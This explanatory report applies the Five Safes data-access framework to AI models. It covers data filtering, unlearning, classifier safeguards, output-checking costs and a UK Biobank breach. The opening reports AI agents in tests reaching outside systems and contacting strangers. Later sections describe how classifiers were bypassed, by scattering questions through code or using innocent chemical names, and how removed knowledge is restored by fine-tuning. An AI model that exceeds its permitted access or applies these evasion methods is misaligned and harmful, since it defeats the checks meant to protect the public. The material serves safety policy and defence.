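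These incidents took place in testing and training, so they don't show how often an agent would misbehave for a vetted customer. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cyber test runs (also reported by 北京商报) found only three incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during tests with partner organisations. But two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so a custodian can't rely on victims to report a problem.

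The ranking from on-site use to downloaded weights reflects how tightly each setting controls the user, but a setting that tightly controls the user can still leave the model free to act. AISI's evaluators were trusted government staff working in a monitored system, yet their agents could contact strangers. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a computer with no network connection has complete control of the model, but the model can't reach anyone. A custodian therefore has to decide separately what the user can take away and what the model can reach.

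Genomics England lets researchers paste text into its research environment but not out of it. A developer could similarly let an agent download approved tools but not post messages, create accounts or upload files. A network connection is harder to restrict to one direction than a clipboard, so the developer would still need live monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent.

When a vetted customer runs an agent on its own network, the customer controls much of the setting. If a bank asks an agent to test its payment system, the bank decides which machines the agent can reach and which passwords it receives. Before granting access, the developer could require the bank to list the permitted systems in writing, put technical blocks on everything else, and name someone at the bank with the authority to stop the test at any hour.

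## Safe data: reducing the hazard in the model itself

A custodian that can't fully control where a model runs or what it can access can still try to make the model itself less dangerous. Statistical offices have long made records safer by removing detail, though this makes the records somewhat less useful.

### How an office removes detail from records

Suppose an office wants to release a file about pay and holds these four invented records:

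| Name | Age | Occupation | Income | Released age | Released occupation | Released income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Cole | 31 | Nurse | £33,000 | 30–39 | Health worker | £35,000 |
| Beth Shaw | 36 | Midwife | £37,000 | 30–39 | Health worker | £34,000 |
| Carl Dunn | 38 | Paramedic | £41,000 | 30–39 | Health worker | £42,000 |
| Dev Rao | 71 | Judge | £189,000 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

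Removing names from the file barely limits researchers, though they can no longer link it to another file by name. It also gives people very little protection, because a neighbour could still recognise a 36-year-old midwife.

The office therefore uses broader categories for age and occupation, which make the three health workers look alike. Desai and colleagues describe a common test for this, k-anonymity, which requires every combination of identifying details to fit at least k records. An intruder who knows that someone is in the file then has at most a one-in-k chance of picking the right record. Here k is three, which they suggest might suit a licensed file, while the safest files might use ten. The broader categories also prevent researchers from seeing that pay rises with age among these three people.

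The judge doesn't fit into any group, so the office suppresses that record. Average income in the file then falls from £75,000 to £37,000, which would badly mislead anyone studying inequality. Finally, the office adds small random changes, called noise, to the remaining incomes so that someone who knows Ann's exact salary can't use it to find her. The changes happen to cancel out here, so the average stays the same, but the nurse now seems to earn more than the midwife. In a large file, noise barely changes averages but obscures the relationships between variables.

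How much of this is necessary depends on the setting. Desai and colleagues sort datasets into five classes, from those with names and addresses to those with no identifiers or extreme values. The judge's record falls in a class between these, along with their example of a 109-year-old man in Brussels. An intruder needs time and either the internet or outside information to identify such a person. A trusted research environment restricts some of those means, so an office could keep the judge's record in a file that researchers use only there.

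### Keeping hazardous material out of training

A developer can't remove dangerous facts from a model the way one would delete a column from a dataset, because the weights that store what it learned from a virology paper also handle other subjects. A developer could instead keep hazardous material out of the training data, train the knowledge out of a finished model, or give the public a version that lacks certain skills. Stricter safeguard classifiers don't reduce the hazard in the model itself, because they block answers but leave the skill in place.

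*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Their filter searched every training document for terms that another model had drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into training.

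In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything the search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked flagged documents in the final phase, which cut the share discarded in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with exam questions on dual-use biology, as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each option separately, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

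The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dual-use biology, more than ten times the resistance of models protected by methods applied after training. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training text.

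In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time. The attacker also needs suitable text, which may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the text and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

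Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. Filtered models then did well on questions about biological threats. An additional safeguard applied after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues argue that giving a model a search tool adds little risk, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is more convincing for experts than for beginners, who may find the right paper but still need it explained.

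Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AISI, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

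However, the loss varied widely by viral family. The largest filtered model lost a lot of skill on the family that includes HIV but almost none on the family that includes influenza, so a custodian worried about a flu pandemic would have gained little from this filter. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences also restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues didn't count the cost of finding the sequences, since most are already public.

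Developers may be able to make such attacks harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, which nobody has shown, the computing would cost about $1,000. That amount would deter few serious attackers, though needing more text might deter others.

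### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering the training data doesn't help a developer that discovers a dangerous skill only when it tests the finished model. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so unlearning would be much more convenient. A typical unlearning method trains the model a little further so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while text on other subjects produces the same activity as before.

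Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several of these methods on harmless skills. In their most informative experiment, they tried to remove an 8-billion-parameter model's ability to program in Perl while keeping its ability in Python and Bash. They tested the model's programs by running them, and allowed the success rates in Python and Bash to fall by at most ten percentage points each.

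Stopping the training at the right moment was hard. In one run that edited all 36 layers of the model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in only six training steps. In three of five further runs, Bash performance fell too far before Perl performance had fallen far enough. The researchers then added Bash to the material the method was supposed to protect, but Bash still failed first in all five new runs.

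Editing only one layer worked better. All five of those runs reached a point where Perl performance had fallen far enough and the other languages were still within the limits, although the researchers chose that point afterwards from saved copies. But eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in every case. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning in earlier research.

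Tests can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. When Proud and Fram tried to remove facts about geography, their deepest edits made the models much worse at completing sentences with the right place name. But the same models still favoured the true answer every time when asked to judge each candidate with a yes or no. Saving a model can also weaken unlearning, because developers usually release models in a less precise number format than the one used in training, and rounding can erase very small changes to the weights. In two early tests, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies.

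These experiments used small models and harmless skills, and a better method may yet appear. For now, a developer shouldn't rely on unlearning alone to make a model's weights safe to release. If the model stays on the developer's servers, outside users can't retrain it unless the developer offers that service. Unlearning could then reduce what an attacker gets by tricking the model, but it would still damage neighbouring skills.

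### Different versions for different users

A developer could avoid that damage for vetted users by keeping a full model for them and a filtered one for everyone else. This is expensive because each combination of skills needs its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get many versions from one run. The method builds on gradient routing, the technique behind the gate that Wybitul proposed for checking credentials.

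One method adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most virology knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can switch the module on for a vetted laboratory and off for the public.

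The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. One training run produced five versions that closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. Gradually turning a module up from zero to full strength restored the skill in its subject and left general performance unchanged. Practitioners compare the Five Safes to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, and this method fits that comparison most closely of all the methods here.

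The method also worked better than ordinary filtering when labelling was poor. When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, the model had as much knowledge of its switched-off subjects as a normal model has after 60% of its training, which is still a lot. With ordinary filtering the figure was 85%, because the filter missed unlabelled virology papers.

Roland and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could recover a missing skill, but they used only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. The modular model did about as well as filtered models in this test, but that is little evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker who has the weights. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful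 assistant.

A simpler arrangement would keep the knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a filtered model and let it consult a database of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users. This would make use of the weakness they found, which is that filtered models can use facts they are given. The developer could also update or withdraw the database without retraining the model. But the approach suits facts better than skills that take practice, such as writing exploits.

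### Lowering one skill and sparing its neighbours

Many data services adjust the detail in their records last, after setting the other controls. The modules and the database are both relevant to whether a developer can do the same with a model's capabilities. ONS can use broader age bands in a census file without changing the other columns. A developer would need to reduce one of the model's skills with similar precision.

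In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered individual words instead of whole documents, so an article about farming that mentioned a disease in passing could stay in the training data without the medical words. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, medical knowledge fell to the level of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents reduced it only to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

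The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology scores fell slightly, but its scores in other sciences and the humanities did not. Maiwald and colleagues also found little effect on non-viral proteins. Developers can therefore separate neighbouring subjects fairly well if they act before or during training. Proud and Fram tried to separate Perl from Bash after training and mostly failed.

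However, vetted users and attackers often want help with the same subject, as in Wybitul's antibody question, and removing virology would stop both. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, and concluded that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed area. Roland and colleagues also accept that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

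Dangerous and harmless skills probably overlap most in cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and tested how well the model predicted similar text. They didn't test whether switching the module off would stop the model from writing an exploit, or whether the model could still find and repair flaws.

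A developer that filters also can't leave this decision until last, because it has to filter before training, long before most users apply. If it filters too much, the model will lack the skill a virologist needs, even if the virologist passes a background check. ONS made its three forms of release from one set of census returns, but a developer would need a separate training run for each filtered version. Modules would let developers decide last, if they work in the largest models. Until then, most developers, like the original ONS laboratory, have to rely mainly on the other controls.

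Filtering makes most sense for knowledge that hardly any legitimate user needs. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes dividing biological knowledge on this basis. Its narrowest set of topics, which includes obtaining dangerous pathogens and evading biosecurity measures, would be kept out of training data, and models would refuse to discuss it with general users. Legitimate scientists could still use controlled-access models for a broader set of dual-use research. This avoids most of the harm that filtering could do to vaccine research, but the other four controls then have to protect most of the dual-use knowledge.

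### Grading biological data by hazard

If fine-tuning can restore a missing skill for less than $100, controlling the data may protect more than controlling the model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade data by what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Main control on access |
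|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Accredited identity, with a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, with a secure environment |
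| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance, with a secure environment |

Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly apply the Five Safes to the secure environments. This is the most direct use of the framework in the field, because the custodian again holds a dataset and can ask the original five questions about it. The harm is different, however, because the records could help create a dangerous capability instead of exposing a patient.

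For safe data, the environment would store only what the research needs and, where possible, a numerical summary of a genetic sequence instead of the sequence itself. For safe settings, it would run on isolated machines with no incoming internet connection. For safe people and projects, researchers and their institutions would sign agreements to use the data only for projects in the public interest. Before anything left the environment, staff would check it for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as private information.

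Under the proposal, an independent board of experts would write the rules. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. This leaves a large gap, because Maiwald and colleagues restored their models' viral capabilities using only public sequences. The grades also assume that the most dangerous capabilities require experimental measurements, such as how tightly a viral protein binds to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If larger models can do the same for transmissibility, the strictest controls would protect data that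 attackers don't need.

More encouragingly, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the models mostly lost skill on those families and kept it on the rest. Models seem to need data on a family to become skilled at it, so restricting measurements of a newly discovered virus could meaningfully limit their skill on that virus.

Secure environments would need far more computing power than most have now, because researchers would train large models inside them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a publicly funded shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They would also bar researchers from taking away the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data, since anyone with the weights would have the capability. For other models, the custodian could require safety tests before release. Its staff would have to judge what a model can do,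 which is much harder than checking whether a table of averages identifies a patient.

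## Safe outputs: what checking costs and what it catches

Even a table of averages takes some skill to check, because aggregate figures can reveal information about an individual. Data services therefore have trained people check results before researchers take them away. AI models produce far more text than any team could read, so developers rely mainly on safeguard classifiers to check it.

### How a table can expose a firm

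Suppose a researcher has analysed business records from one town and wants to release the first three columns of this invented table. The checker can also see the last column.

| Industry | Firms | Total turnover | Largest firm's turnover (checker only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 24 | £36m | £4m |
| Printers | 2 | £9m | £6m |
| Chemical makers | 12 | £200m | £184m |
| All three | 38 | £245m | £184m |

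Checkers call a group like the printers a small cell. Either owner could subtract their own turnover from £9 million and learn the other's. Custodians usually prevent this with a threshold, a minimum number of people or firms behind any published figure. For patient records, OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* tells researchers to remove every count of seven or fewer and round the rest. They must also calculate percentages from the rounded counts, since a reader could use an exact percentage to work out the exact count.

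The chemical makers would pass a threshold of ten, but one company has 92% of their turnover, so the published total would tell its rivals roughly how much it sells. Statisticians call this dominance. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe two common tests for it:

- Under the NK rule, the largest N contributors must supply less than K% of the total. If N is 2 and K is 90, and the second-largest company sells £6 million, the top two supply 95% and the cell fails.
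- Under the p% rule, the contributors outside the top three must together come to at least p% of the largest one. If p is 10, they need £18.4 million. All eleven smaller companies together sell only £16 million, so the cell fails this test too.

The researcher could withhold the chemical makers' turnover and merge the printers with the bakeries, giving a combined group of 26 firms and £45 million. A reader could still work out the chemical makers' turnover by subtracting £45 million from the overall total of £245 million, so the researcher would have to withhold that total as well. Withholding it fails if somebody else has already published the town's total. Comparing separate releases to recover a withheld figure is called differencing, and a checker who looks at one request at a time can easily miss it.

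### Fixed rules and judgement

A custodian can treat its thresholds as hard limits. This is quick and consistent, and a computer can do much of the checking. But Preen and colleagues argue that it is extremely difficult to write a rule that is neither too strict nor too loose, and they illustrate this with zeros. A zero in a table of incomes may reveal that nobody in a district earns above a certain amount, which tells a reader something about every resident. A zero for people who were born without an organ and later developed cancer in it reveals nothing, so any fixed rule about zeros will get one of these cases wrong.

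A custodian that relies on rules alone may give up some protection against disclosure. DataSHIELD, a system for analysing sensitive data remotely, needs no human checkers because it gives researchers only a restricted set of commands. But it lets them see maximum and minimum values, which other services typically prohibit because a maximum may be a single person's figure.

The alternative is to treat thresholds as a starting point. A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the output discloses nothing sensitive, that it matters to the research and that the case is unusual. The checker then decides. Researchers and checkers both need training, and two checkers may disagree, so each decision takes more work. The extra work is worthwhile when the exceptions are scientifically valuable, as they often are in research on rare diseases.

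Checkers can save time by knowing which kinds of result rarely cause trouble. Preen and colleagues describe a scheme, proposed by Ritchie and others, that sorts statistics into 14 groups with shared risks and classifies 12 of the groups as safe or unsafe. Tables of counts, averages, medians and maximums are unsafe and need a closer look. Regression coefficients, which describe how one variable changes with another, are normally safe. Checkers usually confirm that there are at least ten more observations than coefficients. Without that margin, a researcher could fit an equation so closely to a few records that it effectively reproduced them.

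### Who checks, and how long it takes

OpenSAFELY's checkers are data scientists, some of them from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Bristol. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), they all take formal training and must pass an exam. Researchers check their own results first, then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and how they have protected it. Two checkers independently mark every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and no file is released until both approve it. Like the researchers, the checkers can't see the patient records, so they judge the results from the form and the supporting figures.

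The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and that the monthly number rose from fewer than ten to more than forty. The median request contained five files. Checkers responded to 91% of requests within seven days and to 49% within two. These times cover only the first response, so researchers who had to correct something waited longer.

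Checking was much quicker than the wait. When reviewers timed 75 reviews in late 2022, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than thirty, so most of the delay must have come from waiting for a checker to be free. A few difficult requests took 30 to 40 minutes each and together used just over 30% of the checkers' time.

The Bennett Institute reports a five-day turnaround for output checks at the ONS Secure Research Service, and OpenSAFELY now aims for five working days. At ICODA (2021), an alliance for sharing COVID-19 data, project leads or workspace administrators could review the outputs and email a list of what they had checked. This saves the custodian a lot of work, but a project lead who wants to publish has a reason to be lenient with their own team.

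Figures on how often checkers refuse a request are harder to find. OpenSAFELY breaks its rejections down by cause but does not report what share of all requests it rejects. About 30% of rejected requests contain counts that researchers forgot to round, and about 20% contain small counts that they should have removed. About 25% lack the context a checker needs, about 10% lack the underlying data, and about 10% use an unsupported file type. So roughly half of the rejected requests posed a possible disclosure risk, and most of the others could not be properly assessed.

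People who have taken a course on avoiding these ordinary mistakes still make them, which is a good reason to have a second person check the outputs. We can learn little about deliberate theft from these figures. They also don't include disclosive results that both checkers missed, because the service would learn of those only if someone noticed them later.

### The cost of an airlock at scale

Output checking is quick when researchers take out few results. If each of OpenSAFELY's two checkers spends 15 minutes on a request, 40 requests a month take about 20 hours. To keep the number down, OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* asks researchers to request mainly results they are about to submit to a journal, plus a few for discussion with outside collaborators, and to request them together.

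UK Biobank would need a far larger operation, and estimated in 2026 that a manual airlock would require more than 80 full-time staff. It had 28,582 researchers to notify when it closed its platform that April. The estimate looks plausible given OpenSAFELY's experience. At two 15-minute checks per request, 80 people could handle about 1,200 requests in a 7.5-hour day, or roughly one a month from each researcher. Assuming a round £50,000 a year per post, including overheads, the airlock would cost at least £4 million a year.

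UK Biobank, which had no check on outgoing files before the closure, expected to start with a manual system and replace it with a largely automatic one. It divided the work into two contracts, one for the airlock, due in October or November 2026, and one for an AI system to judge the files, due between April and June 2027. It expects automation to be cheaper and more consistent than people. It describes the system as the first of its kind, so there is no comparable service whose error rate could confirm this.

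### Partly automatic checking

A less ambitious approach is to automate the routine tests and leave the decision to a person. Preen and colleagues built free tools for this called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs). A researcher writes the usual command for a table or regression and puts "acro" in front of it. The software produces the result, runs the threshold and dominance tests, and reports whether the result passes, fails or needs review. The researcher can then suppress or round the risky figures, or explain why an exception is justified, before a checker sees anything. Checkers see the results and the reasons together in a separate viewer, which OpenSAFELY helped to design.

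A pass means only that the output met the minimum tests staff would otherwise do by hand. SACRO does not check for differencing, partly because it runs when a researcher creates a table and it has no access to earlier releases. In the invented example, it would catch the printers and the chemical company but not the town total in somebody else's paper.

Preen and colleagues expect the tools to reduce costs and speed up checking, but no one appears to have published a comparison of how long the same work takes with and without them. Software can detect small and unrounded counts, which account for about half of OpenSAFELY's rejections, before a researcher submits a request, so it could avoid many second rounds of checking. It would help less with the long reviews that take up so much of the checkers' time, if those are long because they require judgement. Services in Scotland, Wales and England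 have nevertheless started to deploy SACRO, and shortages of trained staff give them good reason to try it. Data and Analytics Research Environments UK, the programme that funded the tools, considers those shortages a barrier to expanding trusted research environments.

### How safeguard classifiers work

A safeguard classifier checks a model's answers while the user waits. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the design that Anthropic's current systems developed from. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful and permitted content, and uses it to generate large numbers of artificial examples. It then trains one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. The second can stop an answer partway through. To change what is allowed, the developer rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

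This first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One weakness was that its two classifiers worked separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless when checked without the question.

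Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This made successful attacks harder to find but cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. They reduced the cost by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flagged as suspicious.

A linear probe can check a model's output with almost no extra computation, because it uses numbers the model has already calculated. As the model generates text, it produces long lists of these numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs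 about 8 billion.

A single odd word could raise the probe's score, so the system uses a running average. If the average passes a set level, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier checks the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger classifier 0.45. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

### What the classifiers miss and what they block

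Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious when one technique got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
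|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best supported of these results. If the older system still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the newest would add less than 1%. This conversion is rough because the older system in this comparison refused far fewer requests than the one described in 2025, so the two were evidently not identical.

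The evidence on missed answers is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and made about 198,000 attempts, but found only one serious bypass. If the system had been no better than the oldest one in the table, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newest system is probably harder to beat, but one bypass is too few to be sure. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find techniques that beat the two-classifier version on every target question.

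These tests count successful techniques, not the share of harmful answers that get through. The closest figure to that share comes from a test on about 7,000 stored attack attempts, in which the best probe, used alone, let harmful answers through roughly 1.4% of the time. A developer can't measure the share directly in everyday use because it never learns about most of the harmful answers it misses.

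A successful bypass may also give an attacker less than the model's full ability. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Some attacks that the checks miss are therefore less dangerous, though a better disguise might preserve more of that ability.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from general traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the month ending 1 January 2026, and covers only weapons topics. Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released the more capable Fable 5 in June. It reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but a session can contain many requests, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. When a classifier triggers on Fable 5, the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

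Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Amazon researchers got past the boundary, and their report led to the government order that took the model offline that month. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could also find the software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, so this miss gave an attacker little extra help.

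The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a rewritten constitution reduced biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier, so professional researchers had to apply to a separate programme with looser biology safeguards.

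*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused their test questions or passed them to the weaker model. This happened with every question on one benchmark, ProgramBench. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a later model, Opus 5, which also uses a probe followed by a second check but switches models less often on cyber requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a bypass of critical severity.

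### Two calculations

Having people check a model's answers as they check research results would take a large staff. Suppose a developer has 1,000 vetted users who each get 200 outputs a day, or 200,000 outputs in total. At one minute per check, the work would take 3,333 hours a day. The developer would need about 444 checkers working 7.5-hour days without breaks, which is nearly one for every two users.

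One minute is optimistic. It is a little faster than OpenSAFELY's usual pace per file, and an expert might need an hour to check an unfamiliar exploit or laboratory protocol. If the developer had two people check everything, as OpenSAFELY does, it would need 889 checkers.

In the second calculation, a classifier checks the outputs first. Suppose 2 of the 200,000 outputs are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These rates are assumptions, though the false-alarm rate is in the range Anthropic has reported for general traffic.

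- Real detections: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day
- False alarms: 199,998 × 0.001 = about 200 a day
- Share of flags that are real: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 200) = about 0.9%

Even with a good classifier, a reviewer would find only about one harmful output in every 106 flags, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. The classifier would also miss one harmful output every ten days on average.

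Still, reviewing about 202 flags is far easier than reading 200,000 outputs. At ten minutes per flag, the reviews would take four to five people. If the developer blocked every flagged output instead of reviewing it, the average user would lose one legitimate answer every five days, which most would probably tolerate.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Most general requests look nothing like weapons work, but vetted security testers and virologists routinely ask about sensitive subjects. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of their outputs, reviewing the roughly 10,000 false alarms a day at ten minutes each would take 222 people. A developer estimating its staffing should measure the false alarm rate among its vetted users rather than rely on the figure for the general public.

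An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% by the fourteenth attempt. But the failed attempts would leave a record. If 200 false alarms a day fell at random across 1,000 users, only about one user a day would receive three or more. A reviewer could start with those accounts, after allowing for jobs such as malware analysis that trigger more alarms.

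### Checking everything, sampling and reviewing afterwards

Under the same assumptions, the main ways of checking outputs compare as follows:

| Method | Checkers needed | Harmful outputs found | Can it stop the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 444 | Up to 2 a day | Yes |
| A classifier reads everything and people review its flags | 4 to 5 | 1.9 a day | Yes |
| People read a random 1% | 4 to 5 | About 1 every 50 days | Only for outputs in the sample |
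| People investigate after an alarm or complaint | Depends on the number of cases | Only those that someone notices | No |

The figure for reading every output is based on human checkers never making a mistake. They probably will make some, because people get bored when only one output in every 100,000 is harmful, a problem classifiers don't have. Both methods mainly check outputs one at a time, so they can miss a series of answers that is harmful only in combination.

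Random sampling takes about as many people as reviewing the classifier's flags but finds about one ninety-fifth as many harmful outputs. It works better for common problems than for rare ones. If a user produced 100 harmful outputs, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A data service could reasonably sample low-risk tables from experienced researchers, because their likely mistakes, such as forgetting to round, are common enough to appear in a sample. But a developer would learn little from sampling about what its classifier misses. In the example, about one output in two million is both harmful and missed, so reviewers would have to read two million outputs on average to find one.

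Review after the event can draw on a user's whole history, but it comes too late to stop the output. Anthropic uses this kind of monitoring alongside classifiers, access controls and safety training. UK Biobank's platform provider sends alerts about suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, only after it happens. Those alerts have led to improvements such as stronger login checks. A custodian can't withdraw a working exploit, though it may still be able to ask a journal to withdraw a published table.

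None of these methods deals well with an output whose danger depends on who receives it. A table that identifies a patient is unsafe for any outsider, so OpenSAFELY's checkers can apply the same test to every researcher. But an approved tester may need the same exploit that a thief using the tester's account wants, and a classifier that reads only the exchange can't tell the two people apart. A human reviewer who knows the approved project has a better chance, and could ask for the kind of justification that a data service requires for an exception.

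Human review becomes affordable if the developer checks only what leaves a closed workspace, not every answer inside it. Suppose the 1,000 users work in such a workspace, where a classifier still screens the model's answers, and each submits one finished product a week. At ten minutes per product, the reviews would take 167 hours a week, or four to five people working 37.5 hours each. Even if two reviewers each spent an hour on every product, the developer would need about 53 people instead of 444. OpenSAFELY similarly keeps its checking manageable by asking researchers to wait until their results are ready before submitting them for review.

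## What the breach record of secure data access shows

Until April 2026, UK Biobank let researchers take files off its analysis platform without anyone checking them first. That month, three sellers on a Chinese marketplace advertised its volunteers' health records. UK Biobank described its access rules in terms of the Five Safes and later published a long account of what went wrong, so the case shows in unusual detail how such controls can fail. It is less clear what a custodian can infer from the breaches it knows about, or from knowing of none.

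### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an Alibaba site where consumers sell to each other. Staff found more than 160 apparently relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

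The board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank published its report in June. The committee gave this account of the listings:

| Listing | What the seller offered | Source of the data | Who exported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tables covering all 500,000 participants, with coded diagnoses | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | An unregistered postgraduate, using a colleague's account |
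| Second | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of records | Apparently two projects, led by hospitals in Beijing and Shanghai | Unknown |
| Third | A smaller set of records with some health outcomes | A project at Tongji Hospital | An unregistered temporary employee, using a registered researcher's account |

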